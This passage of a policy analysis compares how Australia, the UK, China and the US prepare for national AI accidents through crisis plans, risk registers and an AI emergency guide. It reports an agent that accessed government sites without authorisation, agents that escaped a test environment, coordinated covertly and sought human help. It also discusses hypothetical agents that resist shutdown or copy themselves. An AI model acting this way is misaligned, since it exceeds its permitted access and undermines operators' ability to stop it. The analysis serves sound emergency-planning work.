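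The auditors were more critical of upkeep. As of July 2024, 32% of the publicly available national plans had not been updated in three years, and until that year nobody had overseen the whole set. The National Emergency Management Agency ran two national exercises a year, mainly about natural disasters, although since 2022 it had added complications such as mass power outages and supply chain failures. At that rate, it would take more than six years to cover all 13 specific hazards once, though other agencies also run exercises. The government could call on a reserve of public servants in a crisis, but they were generalists, and PM&C's own 2023 review had found a shortage of people qualified for crisis management.

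These findings give opponents of a separate AI plan a good argument. A government that struggles to update its current plans and has too few people to staff them may gain more from improving those plans than from writing another. But the findings also weaken the claim that existing plans are good enough. A plan that had gone three years without an update by July 2024 was last revised before ChatGPT's release, and officials who had rehearsed mostly for floods and fires had little practice with failing software.

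The September 2024 version addresses some of this by requiring a committee of senior officials to review the list of hazards every year and the full set of plans at least every three years. The committee could add AI to the list without a new law.

### Australia's commitment on AI, and its first test

The National AI Plan commits the government to responding to major AI incidents through "existing processes and frameworks", including the crisis framework. The government also promised to consider how the framework handles harms from AI, so that roles and responsibilities stay clear. The plan does not call for an AI entry in the framework but leaves room for one later, with no date set for a decision. PM&C's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* (2025) records only minor administrative updates in September 2025, the last revision before the AI plan.

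In its March 2026 response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) again pointed to the crisis framework as its overarching policy for AI incidents. By then it had given 29.8 million Australian dollars over four years to a new AI Safety Institute, which advises ministers and regulators but does not regulate. Other AI safety work is spread across the cabinet. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues assign online harms to the communications minister, privacy to the attorney-general and workplace safety to the employment minister. None of the priorities they list concerns emergencies.

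Some critics doubt that so many bodies can work together. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, count at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies on the use of AI in Australian governments alone. They argue that relying on existing agencies would take money, commitment and "a degree of coordination between agencies we have not witnessed to date". They are legal scholars writing about everyday regulation, where agencies may go years without needing to agree. Their criticism applies less to crisis managers, who have a mechanism for bringing agencies together quickly, but it still applies to the preparation needed before a crisis.

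The first test came within months, when OpenAI told the government that one of its unreleased models had done something it was not meant to do during an internet research task and caused a cyber incident, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review that followed. The prime minister's office described a "rogue AI agent" that had got into government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that OpenAI has said this was unintentional. It was therefore an accident, or a near miss if unauthorised access does not count as harm.

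PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government's incident processes were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new in any important way, so departments outside the technical agencies did not consider its wider implications early on. The review recommended faster information sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the federal response to major cyber incidents.

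This shows a weakness in organising a response around consequences. The agent seems to have done little immediate damage, and the reviewers thought the incident mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its direct effects. Officials who escalate according to visible harm will tend to treat such an event as minor. If the same model could do much worse the following week, they would have lost their best chance to prepare.

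The review also supports the all-hazards view. It predicts that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of hazard, including ones unrelated to cyber security, and concludes that every agency that leads on a hazard should reassess its risks and response plans. A single AI plan in one department would not achieve that. An energy ministry, for example, would still have to consider AI in the grid even if a technology ministry had a plan.

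On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, but this does not yet create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated AI regulator with "significant penalties". Less than a year after the National AI Plan, Australia is moving away from relying only on existing regulators, but it remains committed to the general crisis framework.

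### The American cyber plan

The United States already has a plan that could cover many AI accidents, the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan. In December 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft revision that, according to Matthews, includes the government's six-level severity scale.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant incident |
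| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable impact expected on, for example, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives |

The levels are defined by expected effects, without reference to intent. If an AI agent accidentally shut down a regional power grid, the incident could therefore rank as high as a foreign attack that did the same, and officials would not need a new scale for AI.

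The draft's division of work suits accidents less well. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate the federal response. The FBI would lead in investigating and countering the threat, CISA would give technical help to the affected organisations, and intelligence officials would gather and analyse information about the threat. CISA's job would be much the same in an accident, but the FBI might have no attacker to pursue. The government would have more use for someone who can get the developer to repair or withdraw the system, and none of the roles Matthews describes quite covers this.

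The public consultation on the draft closed on 14 February 2025, and in late 2026 Matthews was still calling the update a draft. Defenders of existing arrangements often assume that officials can adapt a plan when the technology changes, but the American experience suggests this can take years. However, a new AI plan would have to go through a similar process and might take just as long.

### Whether an AI plan would be an exception

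Advocates of a separate plan can accept most of the all-hazards argument and still reject its conclusion. In The Strategist, Grundy and Sadler point out that the Australian framework is already "organised around specific hazards", each with its own leaders and national plan. On this view, AI would get its own plan within the framework, as other hazards do, and the National Coordination Mechanism would still coordinate everyone involved.

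The framework's history supports those who want a separate plan for AI. Officials added cyber incidents to the list after a review of past crises found that responsibilities were unclear, which is close to what the 2026 review found about AI. They added space weather because it threatened critical infrastructure. The government decided that solar storms needed their own plan even though they do their damage through power cuts and lost communications, which it already had ways to deal with. That decision is especially awkward for anyone who opposes hazard-specific plans on principle.

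A defender of the present list could argue that a hazard should have its own plan only if it requires contacts, expertise or decisions that the other plans do not supply. Solar storms need specialist forecasters, and radiation leaks need people who can measure doses. AI accidents would justify a separate plan if responders regularly needed developers' engineers or had to decide whether to shut down a model, unless the cyber plan could cover both with small changes. A weaker argument is that solar storms affect a short and familiar set of systems, whereas AI might fail anywhere. Cyber incidents are just as varied, and they have a plan.

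As a compromise, governments could keep the existing lead ministers and give them all the same short AI supplement. The energy minister would still lead in a power cut and the health minister in a hospital failure. The supplement would list developers' duty engineers, name a technical adviser at the safety institute and state who may order a system offline. This would avoid most of the boundary disputes. It would also take less work than having the agencies behind 13 different hazards update their plans for AI separately, since many of them would need the same contact details.

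## Should AI accidents be listed as a national risk?

A government can deal with AI accidents in its risk assessments in three ways. It can list them in the national risk register as an acute risk with their own scenario, as the UK does with floods. It can treat AI as a chronic risk, or as something that worsens listed risks such as cyberattacks, and give accidents no entry. Or it can assess them in a specialised or classified register. The UK has done all of these except give AI accidents their own entry. Australia has no public national risk assessment, so it would have to create one before it could list AI accidents.

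| Approach | What planners get | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Acute risk with its own entry | A lead department, a worst-case scenario and scores | Detail about AI systems, and other forms the accident might take |
| Chronic risk, or a factor that worsens other risks | An account of long-term trends and their links to listed risks | A particular event to rehearse |
| Specialised or classified register | Detailed scenarios, for officials with access | Anything that hospitals and councils can use, unless officials publish it |

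### The UK's record from 2023 to 2026

According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) listed 89 risks, up from 38 in the 2020 edition, and many of them had previously been confidential. The register's chapter on accidents and systems failures covered events ranging from rail accidents to the loss of satellite positioning and timing. It did not include AI accidents, because the government classed AI as a chronic risk. The government's *Foreword* to the register describes AI as a technology that brings opportunities "but also a number of risks".

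Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it. Tech Monitor reported that he asked the prime minister to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council.

The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 has a four-page chapter on AI. The chapter concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, poisoned training data, breaches of privacy and copyright, disinformation, fraud, child abuse imagery, lost jobs and tax revenue, inequality and energy use. It warns that AI might advance faster than safety measures, but it does not mention loss of control or describe any sudden accident.

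A diagram in the chapter gives examples of how AI connects with other risks. Only two of these are acute risks, and both are deliberate attacks, one a cyberattack and the other using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The published examples are mostly about how criminals and hostile states might use AI, although officials who treat AI as something that worsens other risks could also consider how a faulty AI agent might cause a power cut. The classified assessment may go further, since departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI affect each acute risk.

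The chronic analysis also has a slow timetable. The government called it a snapshot and promised another before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. By contrast, it has published three editions of the main register since 2023. AI changes every few months, so the slower document is poorly suited to hold the main public assessment of its risks.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He replied that officials keep all the risks under review, that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss of control. Kanishka Narayan (2026), then a junior minister in the science department, answered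 a related question in March, also under the title *Artificial Intelligence*. He acknowledged that many experts take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously.

The next register came out on 14 July. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process, cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems, and the "digital resilience failure" modelled on the CrowdStrike outage. None of the additions it described is an AI accident. In the companion guide, the UK government still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. It also says it monitors how AI affects the listed risks, and its example is again an attack, in which AI makes hacking faster and easier for beginners.

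Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the new edition to Parliament. He said the speed of AI's evolution demanded attention and warned that AI offered criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks.

Ministers spoke differently about accidents after a series of incidents that summer. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended. One had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days. All the incidents began in testing or development, and Narayan thought that existing security practices and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But he warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling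 it.

In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) went further, warning that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are set up to handle. This is hard to reconcile with treating AI only as a chronic risk, because the government classes fast-moving incidents that need an emergency response as acute risks. Ministers are now preparing for such an incident, though it has no entry in the public risk register. The summer's incidents do not establish how likely such an event is, or whether it would do enough damage to rank among the country's worst risks.

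### Whether "digital resilience failure" covers AI accidents

A defender of the 2026 register could answer that its new outage scenario already covers AI accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the scenario includes the shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, as well as widespread failure of smartphones and other smart devices. The UK government counts this among the country's most significant risks and places it in the same box of its risk matrix as severe space weather and an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease.

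The register included accidental technology failures before that. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an earlier edition put the chance of a failure at critical financial market infrastructure above 25%. So officials do not object in principle to listing accidents involving computers.

The outage scenario would work well for some AI accidents. Suppose an AI coding agent writes a faulty update that crashes millions of computers. Airports, hospitals and banks would need the same help as they did after the CrowdStrike update, and for the first day it would hardly matter whether a person or an AI had written the code.

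It fits less well if the AI system keeps running. In an outage, staff know at once that something is wrong and can turn to paper. But when an agent merges the records of patients with the same name, as in the hospital example earlier, every screen still works, so staff may trust the records for hours and give somebody the wrong drug. Engineers also try to restore systems as fast as possible after an outage, whereas here they may need to switch off a system that appears healthy. If the agent has also copied itself to other computers, restoring the service before they have found the copies could make things worse.

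The government could partly address this by adding a variation of the outage scenario in which systems stay on but nobody can trust what they do. That would take much less work than writing a new entry, but it would leave out most of what responders need to know about an agent that resists being switched off.

UN advice gives little support either way on whether AI needs its own entry in a national risk register. *When digital systems fail*, from the UN's disaster risk reduction office (UNDRR), recommends that governments recognise unintentional digital disruptions as a core risk, which the UK has largely done with its outage entry. The paper also warns of a "digital pandemic", a failure of critical digital systems that grows and spreads faster than present arrangements can manage. But the causes it considers are natural hazards, failing infrastructure and systems that depend on each other.

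### What an entry would add

The most immediate benefit of listing AI accidents would be a named department in charge of them. In March 2026, Narayan answered questions about loss of control on behalf of the science department. His September statement came from the Cabinet Office. The October announcement came jointly from the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. These bodies may have divided the work clearly among themselves, but a hospital manager would struggle to guess which of them was in charge of AI accidents. Every risk in the register has a lead department, so officials would have to choose one to write an entry.

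If officials scored the impact of AI accidents as catastrophic, the highest score, the entry might bring closer government attention as well as an owner. In its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government reported that the Cabinet Office and the lead departments had updated the governance of each catastrophic risk. A ministerial committee on resilience, set up in July 2024, oversees the longer-term work. AI accidents would presumably get less attention if officials gave them a lower score.

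An entry would also give other organisations a scenario to plan with. In an invented example, several water and electricity companies use the same AI agent to schedule maintenance. After an update, the agent begins to shut down equipment that it wrongly classifies as unsafe, and it restarts itself when staff try to stop it. Two million people lose water or power for three days, 60 people die, and the damage costs £700 million. On the register's scale, those deaths and costs would suggest a moderate impact, the same level Infosecurity Magazine reported for the new cyberattack on water infrastructure.

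With even a short description like this, a hospital could check whether its generators would last three days and whether its suppliers use the agent. The water companies would have a reason to find out how to shut the agent down permanently.

Local responders in the UK have a legal duty under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to assess the emergencies they might face. The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* cites this duty and refers readers to the national register. According to NHS England's *Risk management*, the national register also guides the assessments behind emergency preparedness in the health service. A borough or hospital is free to add AI accidents itself, but few borough emergency teams could write a credible scenario for a failing AI agent, and it would be wasteful for every local resilience forum to try separately.

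Supporters of listing also hope that it would lead to exercises. The Cabinet Office has run the UK's largest ever pandemic exercise, and in 2027 the government will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, on hybrid attacks. Both cover listed risks, but Covid-19 and Russia explain the exercises much better than the register does. Listing AI accidents would give exercise planners a ready-made scenario, but ministers would still have to decide that it was worth several days of their officials' time.

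Public scrutiny is a stronger reason to list AI accidents. In his answer, Jarvis told Parliament that a department's register includes loss-of-control scenarios, but not what happens in them, how officials score them or what preparations anyone has made. MPs cannot easily challenge officials' assumptions without those details. Jones could criticise the government in 2023 because he could read the published register and see how little it contained about AI. The UK government describes its approach to the register as "transparent by default", so the burden is on those who want to keep an AI scenario private to justify doing so.

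An entry would not have to be permanent either. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office removed disruption of Russian gas supplies from the register because the UK had come to rely less on Russian gas. Officials could remove AI accidents in the same way if they turned out to be easy to contain.

### Objections to an entry

People who agree that AI accidents are dangerous may still disagree about what to put in the risk register entry. The invented scenarios below would all qualify.

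| Scenario | Who might lead | What responders mainly have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty agent corrupts records in many hospitals | Health department | Keep patients safe while staff work by hand |
| Agents escape from a developer's test and disrupt a telephone network | Department responsible for telecoms or cyber security | Get the developer to stop them, and close the route they used |
| A model copies itself to computers abroad and resists shutdown | Cabinet Office | Find the copies, and persuade foreign companies and governments to cut them off |

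An entry based on the hospital case would be manageable but might do little to prepare anyone for the other two cases. If officials chose the self-copying model instead, many experts would object that it was too speculative, and a local planner might not know what to do about it.

The UK government already plans for "disease X", a future pandemic whose cause nobody yet knows. Its scenario assumes that half the population falls ill, though the government admits that the real proportion could be higher or lower. An entry for AI accidents could likewise assume, for example, that several essential services fail for three days and that the developer cannot stop its system in the first 24 hours. Officials would find the likelihood and impact of such an accident harder to score, because they have no history like that of past pandemics, which gives them some idea of how often diseases spread and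 how many people they kill.

Another objection is that an AI entry would count the same events twice, since the register already lists cyberattacks, power cuts and digital failures. But the government already includes overlapping risks. The register has three separate entries for flooding from the sea, rivers and heavy rain. It also lists disruption to space-based services separately according to whether the cause is deliberate, accidental or natural. A broken satellite affects a ship's captain in much the same way whatever the cause, but the likelihood, the warning time and the people who can help are different. AI accidents could have their own entry for the same reasons.

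Careless officials could distort the likelihoods by counting the same event under two entries. Suppose they give a national power cut a 4% chance, including one percentage point for cuts caused by faulty AI agents in the grid. They also give AI accidents a 2% chance, half of it from those same power cuts. Adding the two entries gives 6%, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 5%. The error would matter to an insurer or a Treasury official comparing budgets, but much less to a hospital deciding whether to test its generators. Officials could largely avoid it by stating which events each entry includes.

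Ministers might also fear that listing AI accidents would cause alarm. The UK government writes the register for professionals, businesses and voluntary groups, and publishes separate advice for households. The register already covers nuclear miscalculation, attacks on the British mainland and a disease that infects half the country, so an AI accident would not be the most frightening risk in it. A more realistic worry is that hospitals and companies would delay using helpful AI tools. Some might, although people kept flying after the 2023 register listed aviation collisions.

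Publishing too much detail could help attackers, for example if a scenario named the AI systems that the water supply depends on. As with other sensitive risks, the government could leave out such details and describe a type of AI system without naming the product or the companies that use it.

The objection I would expect emergency planners to press hardest is that listing a risk does not prepare anyone for it.

 

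*Half of the National Risk Register is Missing*, a commentary by the London defence think tank RUSI on the December 2020 edition, argued that the register should be "more than a list of bad things which can happen to us". It called for a better system of risk management behind the list, so that analysts could anticipate and reduce shocks.

Some evidence suggests that priorities in one risk register are not reliably carried over to others. In March 2026 the board of NHS England questioned how its preparedness work corresponded to its own risk registers, because one of the main registers included cyber risk but not pandemic risk. If this can happen with pandemics six years after Covid-19 began, adding AI to the national register could easily change little in hospitals.

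The government can also prepare for AI accidents without listing them. Narayan announced in September that it had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. That money may improve readiness more than a register entry would. But a central team cannot find out in advance how every hospital and water company would manage without its AI systems, and those are the organisations that use the register.

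### The pandemic that planners expected to be influenza

Covid-19 is the best British example of the government planning wrongly for a listed risk. Officials had planned for a pandemic, but they based their scenario on influenza and so misjudged how the emergency would unfold.

The difference mattered because planners who expect influenza can count on existing antiviral drugs and a familiar way of making vaccines. In early 2020 there was no licensed vaccine or drug for any human coronavirus, and people without symptoms were spreading the disease. Governments had to rely on testing, isolation and lockdowns for most of the first year, and influenza plans were less useful for these measures.

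An AI entry could go wrong in a similar way. If officials modelled it on the CrowdStrike outage, planners would prepare for a fault that stays the same while engineers repair it. But an AI agent might look for another route when engineers block the one it is using.

Just as the government now plans for all five routes by which diseases spread, officials could plan around the ways in which an AI accident might travel:

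- through a shared model that many organisations use
- through faulty software that an AI system has written
- through passwords or network access that an agent has obtained
- through other AI agents with which it communicates
- through people whom it persuades to act

This list is illustrative, but agents did several of these things in the incidents Narayan described. They reached real systems their operators had not meant them to reach, set up channels to coordinate with each other, and in some cases tried to get people to act for them. A plan that covered only shared models would not have covered any of these actions.

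In *Risk management in the UK*, the Cambridge-based Centre for the Study of Existential Risk urged the government not to focus only on pandemics after Covid-19, because the next catastrophe might be entirely different. Supporters of general preparedness can cite this advice against writing increasingly specific register entries, but it is also a reason to list a disaster before it happens. The government clearly learns from events, since the 2026 register drew on the CrowdStrike outage, reported cyberattacks on water companies and the 2025 power cuts in Spain and Portugal. If it waits for the same kind of evidence about AI, it will not publish its first AI scenario until after a serious accident.

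The influenza mistake is a poor reason to leave AI accidents off the register, since leaving pandemics off would not have helped anyone prepare for a coronavirus.

### Using the registers together

A specialised register can supplement a national entry rather than replace it. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers infectious diseases, environmental hazards and other health emergencies over the next five years. According to the assessment, it complements the national register by giving a more detailed view. Health specialists can use this fuller document, while pandemics remain in the national register, where a council or a supermarket can find them.

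The same arrangement could work for AI. The government's AI risk register could hold the technical scenarios and sensitive details, while the analysis of chronic risks could cover slower changes such as people's growing dependence on automated decisions. The national register would need only one or two accident scenarios, written for people who run hospitals, power companies and councils.

An AI accident might still fail the screening described earlier, in which officials asked about consequences that no other risk captured. A simple outage caused by AI would probably fail, because digital resilience failure is now in the register. An agent that keeps acting after people try to stop it has a better claim, because the harm continues until somebody contains it. But the screening question was about consequences, not what responders have to do, so supporters of listing it would need to show that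 the difficulty of stopping the agent changes how many people it harms and for how long.

If officials are not ready to score AI accidents, they could publish one scenario from the existing AI risk register without a score and name the department that would lead the response. Hospitals and councils could then rehearse the scenario, and MPs could ask that department what it had prepared.

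## What China, the United Kingdom and the United States have prepared

China has two national emergency documents that cover AI, but one mentions it only in passing, and the other deals mostly with harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. People who want a dedicated plan nonetheless often hold up China as the model. Grundy and Sadler, in an article also published by Open Forum as *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, call China the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. They define such a crisis as a threat to public safety or national security that involves a frontier AI system, including a system that has escaped human control.

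### China's national emergency plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. The Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed the full text. The plan sorts emergencies into four types: natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order such as terrorism. Accidents include factory disasters, oil spills and nuclear accidents, as well as incidents that affect cyber, data or information security.

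None of the four types mentions AI. The term "AI security" appears once, in a later passage that directs local governments and ministries to watch for early signs of trouble in areas such as weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", so the term can include accidents.

Zhang and colleagues read this passage as a sign that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, because it puts AI next to earthquakes and epidemics. But the list also includes crop pests, unusual financial movements and where people are travelling. AI's inclusion therefore shows that officials are supposed to watch AI, but it shows very little about how much harm they expect. Grundy and Sadler overstate the text when they write that the plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster.

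Stronger evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view comes from outside the plan. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China should set up systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The State Council then promised a "rapid, effective response" to risks from emerging technologies such as AI in a white paper on national security.

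Even without an AI entry, the plan would apply to many AI accidents, much as Australia's crisis framework would. Officials grade most emergencies as general, relatively major, major or especially major. County governments normally command the response to general emergencies, cities to relatively major ones and provinces to the two highest levels, while the national leadership makes the main decisions in especially major ones. National ministries coordinate within their own fields: the health commission for health emergencies, the Ministry of Emergency Management for industrial accidents and natural disasters, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office for cyber, data and information security. The plan does not assign AI to any of them.

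Suppose chemical plants in two provinces use the same AI agent to run their cooling systems, and a faulty update makes it turn the cooling off, causing fires. The Ministry of Emergency Management would have a claim to lead because fires at chemical plants are industrial accidents, and the cyberspace office might have one because the fault is in software. The provinces would have to respond jointly or let a higher authority take command. The national leadership could settle this by creating a special command body, but only after someone noticed that the fires had the same cause. The plan provides for panels of expert advisers but does not require any of them to understand AI.

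Some of the plan's general rules suit AI accidents well. Officials must immediately report any event that might become a major emergency, whatever its current grade. They should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely, high-risk and unusual. In Australia, by contrast, departments were slow to consider the wider implications of a rogue AI agent that had done little visible damage. The Chinese rules would have given an official a reason to escalate the same incident earlier, though the official would still have had to recognise it as a warning.

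Under the plan, officials can also face disciplinary action if they fail to write the emergency plans they are responsible for or to hold regular drills. The plan leaves detailed triggers and procedures to specialised plans for particular kinds of emergency. Grundy and Sadler want Australia to have a specialised plan of this sort for AI, but China's general plan does not call for one.

### The guide for AI companies

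The Chinese document closest to an AI crisis plan is a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. TC260, a technical standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Cyberspace Administration as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

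According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, the guide applies to the companies that provide these services and to the government departments that respond to incidents. Most of the detailed work falls to the companies, in four phases:

- **Preparation.** The company writes a response strategy, with measures for each kind and level of incident. It sets up a response team, trains its staff and holds drills. It also maintains lists of keywords and a database of known risks.
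- **Monitoring and early warning.** The company watches what goes into and comes out of its model, along with the model's parameters and network traffic, and sets up automatic alerts.
- **Response.** Staff classify the incident, activate the plan and contain the problem, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model. They then investigate, restore the service, test it and report to regulators.
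- **Review and improvement.** The company audits its response and updates its strategy, manuals and training.

The guide has four severity levels, with Level 1 the most serious. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2. Companies decide the level from the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. They do not have to establish whether anyone intended the harm, so an accident can rank as high as an attack.

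Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, lists the events that a company must report immediately, including any incident at Level 3 or above, a large data leak, a violation of core social values, and any problem that occurs more than five times in 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users. The numerical triggers leave much less to judgement than Australia's definition of a crisis does.

The guide would work well for an accident in which the company still controls its system. Suppose an update makes a medical chatbot recommend ten times the correct dose of a common painkiller, and 12,000 people use it before the company notices. The number of users alone would require an immediate report. The response team could suspend the chatbot, retrain it and test it before turning it back on. But suspending the official service would not stop an agent that had copied itself elsewhere.

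### Whether China has an AI crisis plan

The guide covers ten categories of incident, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) reports that the committee took its classification from an existing national standard, which helps explain why the most prominent categories are harmful content, data security and cyberattacks.

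Content control is a large part of the guide, as the headline of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) reflects. Harmful content includes whatever other Chinese standards define as illegal information, and a violation of core social values is enough to require a report. A chatbot that spreads a forbidden political claim could set off an emergency response even if nobody was in physical danger. But content control is not the guide's only purpose, because the harmful content category also includes AI systems that teach people how to hack computers, and the guide covers tampering with AI models.

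AI Safety in China found that the guide refers briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks but not to loss of control. The guide therefore omits one of the main cases in Grundy and Sadler's definition of an AI crisis. TC260 did address loss of control that same month in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published with China's national computer emergency response centre. Zhang and colleagues report that the framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. However, the framework is a non-binding statement of risks and safety measures, and the principle does not give a company an emergency procedure to follow if its agent escapes.

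Concordia AI is more hopeful, suggesting that the reporting channels and response teams set up under the guide could later help with more dangerous AI systems. That seems right for communication, since a regulator who already knows a company's response team will reach it faster in any emergency. It is less convincing for containment, because practice in suspending chatbots does little to prepare anyone for a system that resists being switched off.

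It is less clear whether anyone has to follow the guide, which is a practice guide from a standards committee and not a law. Li writes that companies "must" report serious incidents, while Digital Policy Alert describes some of the other measures, such as response teams, as recommendations. The guide supports a 2023 regulation that binds providers of public-facing generative AI, many of which have to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A company that needs a regulator's approval has a good reason to follow that regulator's advice on emergencies. That incentive is weaker for AI systems used only by a company's own staff, like the agent in the chemical plants, and such systems may do more physical damage than a public chatbot.

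The national plan requires regular drills, and the guide recommends them. Neither is evidence that officials have rehearsed an AI accident, and a company could follow the guide by rehearsing a data leak.

China's response to an AI agent called OpenClaw gives some idea of how its officials act in practice. The agent, which is open-source and so can be downloaded and modified by anyone, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In March the computer emergency response centre warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its users and delete their emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that behaved abnormally. Zhang and colleagues point out that these risks fall far short of a catastrophe,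 but officials did act before an accident had caused a national emergency, using ordinary warnings and restrictions without a dedicated AI crisis plan.

China has national emergency guidance specific to AI, but arguably not a national plan for an AI crisis. A government that copied both documents would have a useful system for handling failures at AI companies, but would still have to decide who leads when an AI accident spreads across several sectors.

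### The United Kingdom: from research to response

The British government started with research and has since moved towards planning for AI accidents. In February 2026 an MP asked how the government was coordinating its preparations for a loss of control over AI. On 5 March, Narayan replied by describing research at the AI Security Institute into whether AI systems could evade human control and how likely they were to misbehave. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow their operators' goals.

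This research might prevent an accident, but it would not coordinate departments during one. Parliamentary answers are often incomplete, and the government may have had arrangements that Narayan did not mention. But the question was specifically about coordination, so a minister with a plan would have had good reason to describe it.

The Cabinet Office came much closer to an answer on 12 October, when it announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute had begun working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Pairing them makes sense because the Centre knows how to help organisations whose networks have failed and the Institute knows how advanced models behave. The government added that a major incident of this kind would require new expertise and capabilities, so it evidently did not think its existing arrangements were sufficient.

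Ministers also said they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI risks, explicitly including loss of control. They would also look at near-miss reporting. In March, Narayan had said only that the government would legislate on AI where the evidence showed serious gaps. By October, the government had identified a bill it might change, and it promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

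The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is leading the wider policy work. Its connection to the prime minister could help settle disputes between departments when an accident affects several sectors. But the announcement did not put the taskforce in charge of emergency response. If an AI agent disabled computers in several hospitals while the new work was under way, the government would presumably use COBR and its usual system of lead departments.

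Much of the October package concerned attacks. The government would extend two pilot projects that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own computer systems. Narayan said he wanted Britain to be one of the hardest countries to attack with AI. He also thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK would suffer a major cyberattack similar to Australia's Medicare breach, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026). OpenAI says its agent got into the government websites unintentionally, so "attack" is an odd word for that breach. Fixing weaknesses helps against both criminals and misdirected agents, but it does not settle who would lead the response to an accident.

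The bill was in the House of Lords when Woollacott's article appeared on 13 October, so ministers could still amend it. The announcement had set out a programme of work but no crisis plan.

### The United States: adapting cyber plans

The main American policy on responding to AI incidents is in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the plan, the government should limit the damage to critical services and infrastructure if AI systems fail. As CNAS explains, the plan gives federal agencies two main tasks to prepare for such failures, and both build on cyber security.

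One task is to add AI to CISA's response playbooks, which are step-by-step guides for federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, are to help. The updated playbooks are also meant to make cyber security officials consult agencies' chief AI officers and CAISI during an incident. This is a sensible way to bring AI experts into a response without creating a new organisation.

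The existing playbooks do not clearly cover accidents. One part deals with software weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting, and the other with confirmed or suspected malicious activity. If a benefits agency found that thousands of its records had disappeared, staff would reasonably suspect an attack and open the playbook. If they then found that the agency's own AI agent had deleted the records while trying to remove duplicates, the playbook would no longer clearly apply, even though they would still have to stop the agent and recover the data.

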